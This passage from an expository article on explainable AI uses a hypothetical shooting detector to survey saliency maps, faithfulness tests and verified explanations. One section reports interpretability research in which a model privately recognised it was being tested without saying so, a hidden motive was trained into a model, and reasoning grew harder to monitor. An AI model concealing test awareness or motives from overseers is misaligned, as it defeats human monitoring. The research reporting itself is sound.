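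Agreement between two approximations is some reason to believe the trace, but it is an odd reason to raise or lower confidence in the answer. A detector that relied on an obvious shortcut could keep its full confidence, because both methods would easily find the shortcut and agree.

### Rules that combine what networks detect

An exact trace is available where explicit rules produce the decision, as with SUE's complex events. Barrett-Powell and colleagues combine the networks' labels using a reasoner based on the event calculus, a logic of time in which a condition started by one event lasts until another event ends it.

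A city might write a rule that reports a shooting if a microphone detects a gunshot and a camera within fifty metres detects a person falling no more than thirty seconds later. If the gunshot comes at 22:40:05 and the fall at 22:40:12, the trace consists of the rule, the two events and the seven seconds between them. The trace contains the steps of the computation, so nobody has to estimate what mattered. A developer can delete the fall, run the rule again and see that it no longer raises an alarm. There is also a trace when the rule raises no alarm. If the fall came 41 seconds after the gunshot, the trace would show that the time limit blocked the alarm.

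The reasoner in SUE also handles uncertainty, using ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities. If the networks assign a probability of 0.8 to the gunshot and 0.7 to the fall, and the two are independent, the rule yields 0.56. An auditor can check the multiplication and question the assumption of independence. For instance, a loud firework could be mislabeled as a gunshot and also cause a real fall by making someone dive for cover.

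The exact trace ends at the networks' labels. An auditor who asks where the 0.8 came from needs a relevance map of the sound network or one of the other approximate methods above. The rules are as readable when a program learns them from examples as when a person writes them, and Barrett-Powell and colleagues also report a demonstration with one such program, FastLAS.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

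A city could instead give the clip to a large language model that accepts images and ask whether it shows a shooting. Many such models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The text might mention the object in the man's hand, the flash and the film lights across the road. An officer can read it without training, and it can include ideas that a saliency map can't show, such as that the man may be acting.

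The chain of reasoning is still an output of the network, and the computation that determines the answer does not have to pass through it. The model's internal activity may already favour "shooting" before the model writes its first word. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, Lindsey (2026) expresses concern that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

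Since Preece and colleagues wrote in 2018, researchers have built tools that turn a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output, into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one that uses two copies of the language model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second produces a reconstruction of the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, on the theory that a description has captured an activation if the activation can be recovered from it.

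The tool finds things that the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic applied it to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In 16 per cent of cases, the tool's descriptions indicated that Claude recognised that it was being tested, though it never wrote this. In another experiment, automated auditors tried to identify a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The tool raised their success rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, but they still failed in most attempts.

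The descriptions can also be false. One included the false claim that the text given to the model contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch this error by looking at the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper on the tool, that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic reads the descriptions for recurring themes and looks for confirmation by other methods. If descriptions of a shooting decision repeatedly mentioned emergency vehicles, a developer would have good reason to test whether the blue lights affected the decision, but the descriptions alone would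 not establish that they did.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. The team reports more progress with tools that turn internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Researchers at Google DeepMind had changed course earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular problems directly.

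In this newer work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use relevance propagation in part of a tool that identifies the concepts a language model represents in its intermediate layers. In their tests, the tool did this more reliably than two earlier versions, although readers are asked to treat the bulletin's results like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

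### Explanations written after the verdict

Some fluent explanations contain no trace of the process that produced the decision. *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection* (Dragar, Peer and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that labels images real or fake and explains the label. Two image classifiers produce a combined score, which the program compares with a threshold. A language model then receives the image and the label, but nothing else from the classifiers. The prompt asks for visible inconsistencies or signs of synthesis if the label is "fake", and for cues that support authenticity if it is "real". For fakes, a second language model shortens the text for lay readers without seeing the image.

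The language model that writes the explanation gets no information about how the classifiers reached their decision. The explanation might point to a malformed hand when the classifiers had reacted to faint regularities in the pixels, and a reader could not tell. The label also determines what the language model looks for, and Dragar and colleagues acknowledge that after a wrong decision it produces evidence for the wrong class. Its supervised training can't have helped, because whenever a training prompt included a label, the label was correct, so the model got no practice with labels that the image contradicted.

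They had good reason to separate deciding from explaining, because a single language model doing both missed 44.8 per cent of the fakes. On 1,000 other images, that model scored 0.772 and the classifiers 0.972 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives real and fake images equal weight. The classifiers scored lower, at 0.860, on the competition's hidden test images. The separation improved the decisions, but the explanation no longer came from the process that produced them.

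One component can make a decision and another can explain it, with the explanation still based on the evidence behind the decision. Klymenko (2026) takes this approach for industrial sensors, such as a gauge in a tank, in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*. When a reading looks wrong, statistical detectors attribute it to a real change in the process, a failed instrument or data corrupted on the way, or they leave the cause undetermined. They also record the evidence, including which tests fired. A language model receives the decision and this record and writes two or three sentences for the operator.

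Before the operator sees them, a program checks that the reply:

- has the required format;
- names the cause that the detectors decided on;
- contains no number that is missing from the record, apart from rounding;
- recommends a next step that belongs to that cause;
- asserts no other cause in any sentence;
- has at most 80 words.

If the record gives a change of 4.23 standard deviations, "4.2" passes and "4.3" fails. When a reply fails any check, or the language model doesn't respond, the operator gets a fixed template filled with the decided cause and the first lines of evidence.

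In 1,300 attempts with four language models, 1,296 replies passed the check, and the other four failed only because of a missing bracket. Passing is weak evidence of quality, however. The smallest model mostly repeated the definition of the cause and quoted a measurement from the evidence in only 14 per cent of its explanations, compared with 65 per cent for the largest. Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and found 46 faithful to the decision and its evidence. Two of the 50 misreported the 40 seconds between the first trigger and the decision as the length of time a reading had been stuck. The check accepted the number because it appeared in the record.

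The checks also do not protect against a wrong decision. The detectors were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the wrong cause, as the rules require. Letting a language model decide would have been worse, though. Given the same evidence without the verdict, the best of the four models was right in 59 per cent of incidents, compared with 90 per cent for the detectors.

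Klymenko's detectors are statistical tests, so their results can go straight into a record. A neural network doesn't produce such results, so a developer has to fill the record with the output of a tracing method. Popoola and colleagues do this for their attack detector, giving its language model the SHAP credits, the imitation rules and outside information on known attacks. For the shooting detector, the record could hold the score, the threshold and the most relevant patches, and a program could reject any sentence that named an object outside those patches. Another model would have to name what each patch contains, and it could make mistakes. But if the relevance map was accurate, when a patrol car stopped beside a broken-down van, the officer would read about blue lights and not about an imagined gunman.

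## Testing whether the trace is true

Nobody can check a trace against the truth, because nobody has an independent record of what the detector based its score on. Drawing a box around the pistol in a test clip and measuring how much of the map falls inside it tests only whether the map is plausible. If the detector relied on a patrol car's blue lights, a faithful map would lie outside the box and score poorly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can annotate where a target is but not what the model relied on, which is hidden inside the model and may lie elsewhere in the picture.

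Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They alter the input and measure how the model's score changes, scramble the network's weights and see whether the saliency map changes, or train a network to rely on a cause they chose and check whether the explanation identifies it. For small networks, they can also prove some properties of the decision mathematically.

### Deleting what the map marks

Suppose a clip scores 0.92 and the map marks the pistol and the hand holding it. The developer paints over that region in every frame, runs the detector again and gets 0.35. She then paints over a randomly chosen region of the same size instead and gets 0.88. The score fell by 0.57 in the first test and 0.04 in the second, so the marked region contains something that matters to this detector. Only the first drop takes the score below the city's threshold of 0.8 and stops the alarm.

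The comparison with random regions is needed because painting over any part of a picture may lower the score. A careful tester averages over many random regions, since a single one might fall on a blank wall and make almost any map look good by comparison.

Published tests usually delete in steps. A program ranks the pixels by relevance, removes the top few per cent, records the score and carries on down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early. One common summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

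AOPC = sum of the drops from the original score after each step ÷ (number of steps + 1), averaged over all test images

If three steps take the score from 0.92 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.35, the drops are 0.32, 0.52 and 0.57, and the value for this image is 1.41 ÷ 4, or about 0.35. If a tester instead removes the least relevant pixels first, a faithful map should give a small value. An insertion test starts from an empty image, restores the most relevant pixels first and measures how quickly the score recovers.

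These look like variants of one test, but they can disagree about the same map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three measures, two of which are simple subtractions:

- sufficiency = score of the full input − score of the marked part alone (lower is better)
- comprehensiveness = score of the full input − score with the marked part removed (higher is better)

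The detector from the earlier example scores a clip 0.90 if it shows a pistol, blue lights or both, and 0.10 if it shows neither. The clip shows both, but the map marks only the pistol. The pistol alone scores 0.90, so sufficiency is 0, a perfect result. Without the pistol, the lights keep the score at 0.90, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the same as for a map that marks only the blank wall. Both results are accurate, because the pistol was enough to raise the alarm but wasn't necessary.

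The remaining measure, infidelity, tests the sizes of the credits in a trace as well as their order:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in score − actual change in score)² over a chosen set of alterations

Which trace has the lower error depends on which alterations the tester makes. SHAP, as before, credits the pistol and the lights with 0.4 each, while a useless trace credits both with nothing. If the tester removes one object at a time, the score doesn't change, so the useless trace predicts perfectly and SHAP has a squared error of 0.16. If the tester removes both objects together, the score drops by 0.8, so SHAP is exactly right and the useless trace has a squared error of 0.64.

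Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, requiring an explanation to reflect the model's behaviour doesn't settle what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, or how to combine the results. A tester has to decide these based on how people will use the explanation. That seems right for the street camera. A developer who suspects a shortcut wants to know whether the lights alone could set off an alarm, which is a question about sufficiency. A man the police stopped because of something in his hand may care more about whether the alarm would have gone off without it.

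### Filling the hole

Deletion tests share a weakness with LIME, because a clip with a region removed is unlike the training data. The fall to 0.35 could be due to the grey rectangle over the man's hand rather than the loss of the pistol. Deleting a random region only partly controls for this, since a rectangle on a wall is less unusual than one in the middle of a body.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the filling matters. They trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and weighs them against each other, to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They then ran deletion tests on 116 scans with seven kinds of saliency map and four ways of removing a patch. Three of the removal methods replace the patch with a fixed brightness, and the fourth, attention masking, makes the network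 skip it. The numbers below are areas under the deletion curve for three of the map types and for a random order of removal. A lower area means a more faithful map.

| How patches are removed | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
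| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best map barely beats a random order and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all the maps clearly beat random. The likely reason for the difference is that a few black patches, far darker than anything in the scans, disrupt the network wherever they fall. A tester who had used only black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was much good.

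The network classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this shouldn't matter in principle, because a faithful map shows what the network did, however well it performed, but they leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger network. Attention masking also works only on networks that use attention. It can't be applied to a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture instead.

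A more natural filling does not seem to solve the problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the fillings that remove information most effectively also make the image least like those the network was trained on. Inpainting, where another model generates a plausible background, did not remove this trade-off.

Another weakness of deletion tests is that their curves are not comparable when clips start with very different scores. A clip that starts at 0.92 can fall much further than a missed shooting that scored 0.30. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) deals with this by grouping cases with similar starting scores and comparing only within each group. A city testing whether its maps were less faithful in the rain than in dry weather would need to do the same, because rain would probably lower the scores too.

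Even a well-run deletion test measures only the output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that neither deletion nor insertion verifies that the model scores the altered picture by the same internal process as the original. For example, a detector might use the blue lights whenever they are present and the pistol only when they are absent. Restoring the pistol to an empty picture would then bring the score back through a process that played no part in the original decision, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the map had found the cause.

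### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains the network has to change when the weights do. For a toy model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in only one layer at a time, and compared the new map with the old one. They also trained a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compared the two networks' maps.

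*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that Adebayo and colleagues quantified the comparison using rank correlation between pixels and two measures of visual similarity. According to the review, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM turned out not to depend on the weights or the training data. Hiley and colleagues later tried Guided Grad-CAM, among other methods, on video. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned. A developer who used one to look for the blue-light shortcut would get much the same map from a detector that had learned nothing.

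Later work made the verdicts less clear-cut. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result depends on how the tester randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that it also depends on the task. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so a map had to distinguish that object from the others. Guided backpropagation passed this version, marking the object that mattered. A method may therefore have failed the original test partly because the pictures had a single object in the middle, where maps from a good network and a random one cannot differ much. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both original tests to networks that locate objects in a scene, which is closer to the street camera.

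Passing the test shows only that the map responds to the network's weights. The map can still mark the wrong thing.

### How reliable the measures are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) also questioned the deletion measures. Two of them, Harborne and Preece, had helped propose the layered explanation. The researchers borrowed a method from psychological testing that checks whether different raters rank the same candidates alike. They treated each picture as a rater and the saliency methods as the candidates.

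They used one network, which classified 86 per cent of its test pictures correctly, and all 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which finds outlines without consulting the network at all. The statistic was Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

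An alpha of 1 means the measure ranks the methods in the same order on every picture, and 0 means the order is random. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest alpha Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48, partly because most measures ranked the edge detector consistently. Without it, the maximum was 0.37.

The measures also contradicted each other. Deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first gave opposite rankings of the methods. The edge detector ranked best in the least-relevant-first test, although it contains no information about the network, so this test measures something besides faithfulness.

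Tomsett and colleagues present this as an example from a single network of how the measures can be unreliable, not as a general law. Later evidence mostly supports them. Poolpol and colleagues found in 2026 that the ranking of the leading methods still changes with the filling, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different measures, treating none as authoritative and reporting where they disagree. Shanklin and colleagues' account partly explains the disagreement, since measures that test different things should sometimes give different results. It is less helpful in explaining why a single measure ranks the methods differently from one picture to the next. Some methods may really be better on frogs and others on ships, and Tomsett and colleagues did find that scores varied with the class of picture.

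A police force may choose the saliency method that scored best on average over ten thousand clips and still get a bad map for a particular alarm. To check that map, the force would have to run the deletion test on the clip that set off the alarm. Running the detector once for every 5 per cent of the picture deleted would take twenty extra runs.

### Planting a cause

When no answer is known, the easiest solution is for the tester to create one. A developer could add a small yellow square to the corner of 95 per cent of the shooting clips, train a detector on them, and confirm that it has learned the square by showing it clips that contain only the square. She then knows that a faithful map should mark the square.

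Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a data set for *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* by pasting pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds, and trained networks to name the garment. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background paired with the garment, and a colour tint over the whole picture. Each matched the right answer in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training pictures. They tested what each network had learned by comparing its accuracy on pictures with only the garment and pictures with only the shortcut. The networks learned the shortcuts, and those trained with the square relied on it heavily.

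The experiment mainly tested a proposed remedy, which is to train a network to have good explanations. One version penalises the network during training whenever its saliency map marks areas outside the garment. Another has no such penalty and adds training pictures that show only the garment. Penalising the map raised the share of the map that lay on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures with a randomly assigned shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Garment-only pictures raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. So a developer can train a detector to produce maps that mark pistols without making it rely much more on pistols.

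Dembinsky and colleagues then tested whether the maps were faithful. Their measure removes pixels in both orders and records at each step whether the network still gives its original answer:

score = sum over all steps of (L − M) × ((n − i + 1) ÷ n)³

Here n is the total number of steps and i is the current step. L is 1 if the answer has stayed the same so far as the least relevant pixels are removed, and 0 otherwise. M is defined the same way for the most relevant pixels. The cube makes early steps count most. With twenty steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

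Faithfulness did not track either of the other results. With the background shortcut at 95 per cent, garment-only pictures made one of the networks more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but the faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. With the square at 95 per cent, combining all the training methods improved accuracy, reliance and the look of the maps, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the training shifted the maps towards the garment more than it shifted the network. The untreated networks, by contrast, often had highly faithful maps, because the maps marked the square the networks were using.

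That last result is the encouraging one for process verification, because a developer looking for shortcuts wants a faithful map that reveals when a detector is unsound. However, the faithfulness score is a deletion test, and Dembinsky and colleagues question whether such tests capture the right notion of faithfulness for networks trained this way. They repeated the test, filling the deleted parts with random noise, and reached similar conclusions.

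The method's main limit is that the tester already knows the shortcut. Someone who planted a yellow square in the corner will recognise it on the map, but a developer who has never thought about patrol cars may see a red patch at the kerb and take it for noise. The tint is even harder to identify, because it covers the whole picture and the map shows only locations. If most of the shooting clips came from cameras under orange street lamps, the detector could learn the colour of the light, and the map might spread over the pavement and walls without anyone realising that colour was the cause. Success with planted squares also applies to a network trained for the test, not to the one used to monitor the street.

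### Faithfulness when the answer is wrong

Testers can also plant causes in written reasoning by adding a hint to the question. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave language models problems the models had just got wrong, with a remark added such as "I think the answer is B". They kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer and wrote a derivation that never mentioned the hint. In one such derivation, each step was flawless, and nothing in the text distinguished it from real problem-solving.

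Their main material was a public benchmark of 1,303 chains of reasoning by four language models, which human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful. They asked how well various tests could tell the two apart and, unusually, asked it separately for right and wrong answers. One of the tests resembles deletion in a picture:

step-removal score = average, over all steps, of the change in the probability of the answer when that step is missing

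A high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps, which should indicate faithful reasoning. Another test counts the steps that a small language model judges not to follow from the earlier ones. Angdembay and colleagues also asked a larger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the chains. The table gives the chance that a test ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

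| Test | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Count of unsupported steps | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Language model as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Knowing only that the answer is wrong | 0.70 | n/a | n/a |

When the answer is right, the step-removal test tends to score true traces as less faithful than false ones. Angdembay and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a story built around a fixed answer no longer supports it. The detector that accepted either a pistol or blue lights made comprehensiveness misleading in the same way, because removing one support for a decision changes little when another remains. Reversing the step-removal score brings it to 0.67 on right answers, about the same as the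 best of the other automatic measures. On wrong answers, no automatic measure was detectably better than chance. The judge also did worse on wrong answers, but it kept some ability to tell true traces from false ones.

Most of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. Annotators marked the reasoning as unfaithful for 233 of the 514 wrong answers (45 per cent) and 107 of the 789 right ones (14 per cent). That is why, on the whole set, checking only whether an answer was wrong identified unfaithful reasoning better than any automatic measure did.

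This pattern is a problem for the street camera because, at a precision of 20 per cent, four in five of the city's alarms are false and belong to the group in which these tests failed. They are also the alarms a developer most needs to understand. If the trace of a false alarm lists a pistol, a flash and a bang, the developer has to know whether the trace is faithful. If it is, those cues set off the alarm, as they did with the film crew. If it isn't, the cause may have been a patrol car, which calls for a different repair. A faithfulness test that works only on correct alarms cannot answer this question, and a single average over all the test clips would hide the failure, because the detector is right about nearly all of them. A developer should at least report the results for false alarms and misses separately.

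It is uncertain how far the result applies to saliency maps. It comes from written reasoning on one benchmark, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The margins of error on wrong answers were wide enough to hide a modest ability. Annotators could probably see whether an answer was right, which may have biased their judgement of the reasoning, although the step-removal score also reversed in the hint experiment, which used no annotators. A deletion test on a picture also runs the same way whether the alarm is true or false. The finding is a good reason to test maps on false alarms, but it isn't evidence that they would fail there.

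Reading the network's internal activity may recover some information that is missing from its outputs. In one of the two models whose internals Angdembay and colleagues could access, a simple classifier trained on the activations reached 0.67 on wrong answers. Its scores had almost no correlation with the judge's, and combining the two worked slightly better than using the judge alone. In the other model, the same approach produced no significant result on wrong answers.

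*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) also gives a theoretical reason to look inside the model. It proves that a test which records only how answers respond to interventions cannot distinguish a model that uses its written reasoning from one that does not, if both respond alike. In experiments on 14,996 reasoning chains from eight models, the tests also often changed their verdicts after edits that should not have mattered, such as rewording the reasoning. More than 80 per cent of this instability came from the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a program's random choices, and would have appeared without any rewording. Combining the verdicts from four seeds removed most of it, so anyone who relies on such a test should run it with several seeds before acting on the result.

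### Proof in place of experiment

Every test so far tries only some of the possible alterations. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) distinguishes an experiment, which shows that a claim about a model is consistent with what the tester observed, from a mathematical derivation, which shows why the claim must hold. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, proved a claim about single decisions of a neural network.

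VeriX divides the pixels of a picture into an explanation and a remainder. It guarantees that the network's answer will stay the same if the pixels in the explanation don't change and each of the others changes by no more than a set amount. This guarantee covers infinitely many altered pictures, which no deletion test could try one by one. The program works through the pixels in order, starting with those that seem to matter least. For each pixel, a verifier (software that proves statements about a network) tries to show that the answer will stay the same even if this pixel and all the pixels already in the remainder change together. If the proof succeeds, the pixel joins the remainder. If the verifier finds a counterexample, which is an altered picture that the network would classify differently, the pixel goes into the explanation and the developer gets the picture.

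In one example, the explanation for a handwritten "2" included black background pixels as well as white strokes. If those background pixels had been white, the digit could have been a 0 or a 3. A relevance map made with the simple rule would leave out the black pixels.

The guarantee takes a long time to compute. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, VeriX took an average of 175 seconds per picture and put 181 pixels in the explanation. For small pictures of traffic signs it took 854 seconds. Anchors, a quicker method without a guarantee, took 13 seconds for the digits and 26 for the signs. Wu and colleagues tested the Anchors explanations by pasting them onto other pictures, and after a thousand such changes only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations still held. This comparison favours VeriX, because its guarantee covered changes of at most 5 per cent per pixel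 for the digits and 0.5 per cent for the signs, while Anchors was tested on whole new backgrounds.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) speeds up the search by reusing work from one pixel to the next. Its program, FaVeX, was up to 16 times faster than earlier methods on networks with 20 to 100 activations (the units that make a network's response non-linear). The paper also changes the definition of an explanation. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time before it can determine whether a pixel matters. VeriX's definition includes every such pixel in the explanation, as if it mattered, but FaVeX can keep these pixels in a separate group of unknowns.

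This makes explanations just feasible for much larger networks. On one with 230,000 activations, an explanation with separate unknowns took an average of 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a small colour photograph, compared with about four and seven hours under the older definition. The averages are over three pictures of each kind. For the digits, the explanation covered 457 of the 784 pixels, and the verifier had reached no conclusion on 249 of those 457. The network also came from research on training networks to withstand small changes, and a city's detector would probably not have had that training.

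A single frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has more than a thousand times as many pixels as one of those digits, so the officer with half a minute will not soon be able to get a verified explanation of a video clip. An investigator with weeks to spare would face a different problem, choosing the size of the permitted change, which Wu and colleagues leave to the user. A proof about changes of up to 5 per cent covers slightly dimmer blue lights but not a street without a patrol car. If the permitted change is large enough to cover the car's absence, the explanation may grow to include most of the picture. If it is very small, the explanation can be empty, because no change within that range would alter the answer.

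VeriX has one advantage over the tests of written reasoning, which is that its guarantee holds equally for right and wrong answers. The guarantee does not cover whether the network had good grounds for its answer. Merry and colleagues note that an explanation of a model can be complete and valid even when the model is wrong about the world. For example, a verifier might prove that the pixels of the blue lights were enough to guarantee the label "shooting". The city would then know for certain that it had to retrain its detector.

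## Judging whether the process was a sound one

Proof that a shooting detector relied on a patrol car's blue lights shows what the detector did, but recognizing this as a bad method takes some knowledge of shootings. That case is easy to judge. It is harder when a chest X-ray detector responds to the outline of the heart or a forgery detector responds to a faint pattern in the pixels, because either may be using a shortcut or may have found something real. To decide, reviewers compare the trace with regions that experts have marked or with a written account of what counts as evidence. They can also edit the input and check that the score changes only when it should.

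### Comparing the map with an expert's marks

Suppose an officer takes a frame of the shop-door shooting, divided into small squares, and marks the 40 squares that cover the pistol and the hand. A saliency map gives every square a value, so the developer chooses a cut-off and keeps the squares above it. Say she keeps 60, of which 30 lie inside the officer's region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that both marked, divided by the area that at least one of them marked:

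IoU = 30 ÷ (40 + 60 − 30) = 0.43

An IoU of 1 means the two regions coincide, and 0 means they don't overlap. A higher cut-off might keep only 25 of the map's squares, 24 of them inside the officer's region. The IoU would then rise to 24 ÷ 41, or 0.59, although neither the map nor the detector has changed.

The pointing game counts a hit if the square with the highest value lies inside the officer's marks, regardless of the region's shape. If 130 of 200 clips give a hit, the hit rate is 0.65. The two measures can give conflicting results for the same picture. In one X-ray from *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the map and the radiologists' outline of fluid around a lung had an IoU of only 0.078, but the map's highest point was inside the outline.

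Saporta and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely people match the reference. Grad-CAM with a network called DenseNet-121 was generally the best combination. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was still about a quarter lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29 per cent lower. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76 per cent lower.

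The main comparison covered only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so wrong decisions don't explain the gap. It also left out false alarms, because there was no lesion for a radiologist to outline.

Newer networks still score below radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports hit rates of 0.58 for DenseNet-121 and 0.38 for a vision transformer on 520 findings from the Stanford images, compared with 0.89 for radiologists. Over all the marked findings, DenseNet-121 scored 0.49 on images from the American hospital that supplied its internal test data, 0.54 at Stanford and 0.33 in Vietnam. These figures don't show that the network's reasoning was worse in Vietnam, because the mix of findings and the people marking them can differ between collections. *XBench* (2025) extends this kind of test to seven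 models that link images with text.

A high hit rate is not always impressive. DenseNet-121 reached 0.96 for enlarged hearts at the American hospital, but an enlarged heart is large and near the middle of the image. A map that always peaked there would probably hit it often, even if the map did not depend on the network.

### When the map and the expert disagree

Poor overlap can result from a flaw in the map or in the model. Saporta and colleagues found that their network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.969. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the map's highest point fell on the device only 36 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM's coarse map may have spread a thin tube over its surroundings, or the network may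 have recognised something that accompanies tubes, such as the posture of a very ill patient. Saporta and colleagues say that it is difficult to know whether the map or the model is responsible.

To find out, a developer can run the faithfulness tests first and blame the model only if the map passes. Or she can skip the map, erase the tube from the X-ray and see whether the score falls. If it stays at 0.95, the score didn't depend on the tube, even if the map marked it.

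Experts also disagree with each other. In the 2026 comparison, about one in nine of the radiologists' own points fell outside the reference outline. For two findings in Saporta and colleagues' test, both areas of the lung that hold less air than they should, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the second group of radiologists did. This is more likely to be because these areas have hazy borders than because Grad-CAM locates them better than radiologists do. A tester should therefore judge explanations against the level of agreement between experts rather than against a perfect score. Measuring that agreement requires at least two independent sets of marks, which many collections lack. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) notes that one radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes in a chest X-ray benchmark, after seeing the keyword for the finding.

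Disagreement between people matters less when a model relies on a shortcut than when the evidence is borderline. Two officers may argue about whether a running figure belongs in the marked region, but neither would include the bodywork of a parked car.

### Written rules and edited inputs

A police force might put its standard in writing, because a box drawn on a picture can't capture sounds, the order of events or properties of the whole frame, such as the orange tint of street lamps. Under a written rule, an alarm could rest on a weapon, a muzzle flash or the sound of a shot. People running could add support but would never be enough on their own, and emergency vehicles and street lighting could not count. A reviewer would check each trace against the rule.

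To apply the rule, a person or another model has to translate the trace into the rule's terms. For example, if a map marks a patch at the kerb, someone or something has to identify the patch as an emergency vehicle. The rule is also limited by what the people who wrote it knew. A force that had never dealt with suppressed weapons might require a loud bang and fault a detector for correctly recognising a quiet shot.

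In a counterfactual test, the developer changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, so she needs neither a map nor an outline. If she erases the patrol car from a clip of a real shooting, the correct answer is still "shooting" and the score should barely move. If she replaces the gunman's pistol with a phone and removes the flash and the bang, the correct answer changes and the score should drop. Replacing the pistol alone would be a poor test, because the flash and the bang would still be good evidence of a shooting.

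The edits resemble those in a deletion test, but the developer chooses them using her knowledge of shootings rather than the map. The result shows whether the detector responds to the right things. As with planted shortcuts, she has to think of the patrol car before she can test whether the detector relies on it.

### What the COVID-19 detectors had learned

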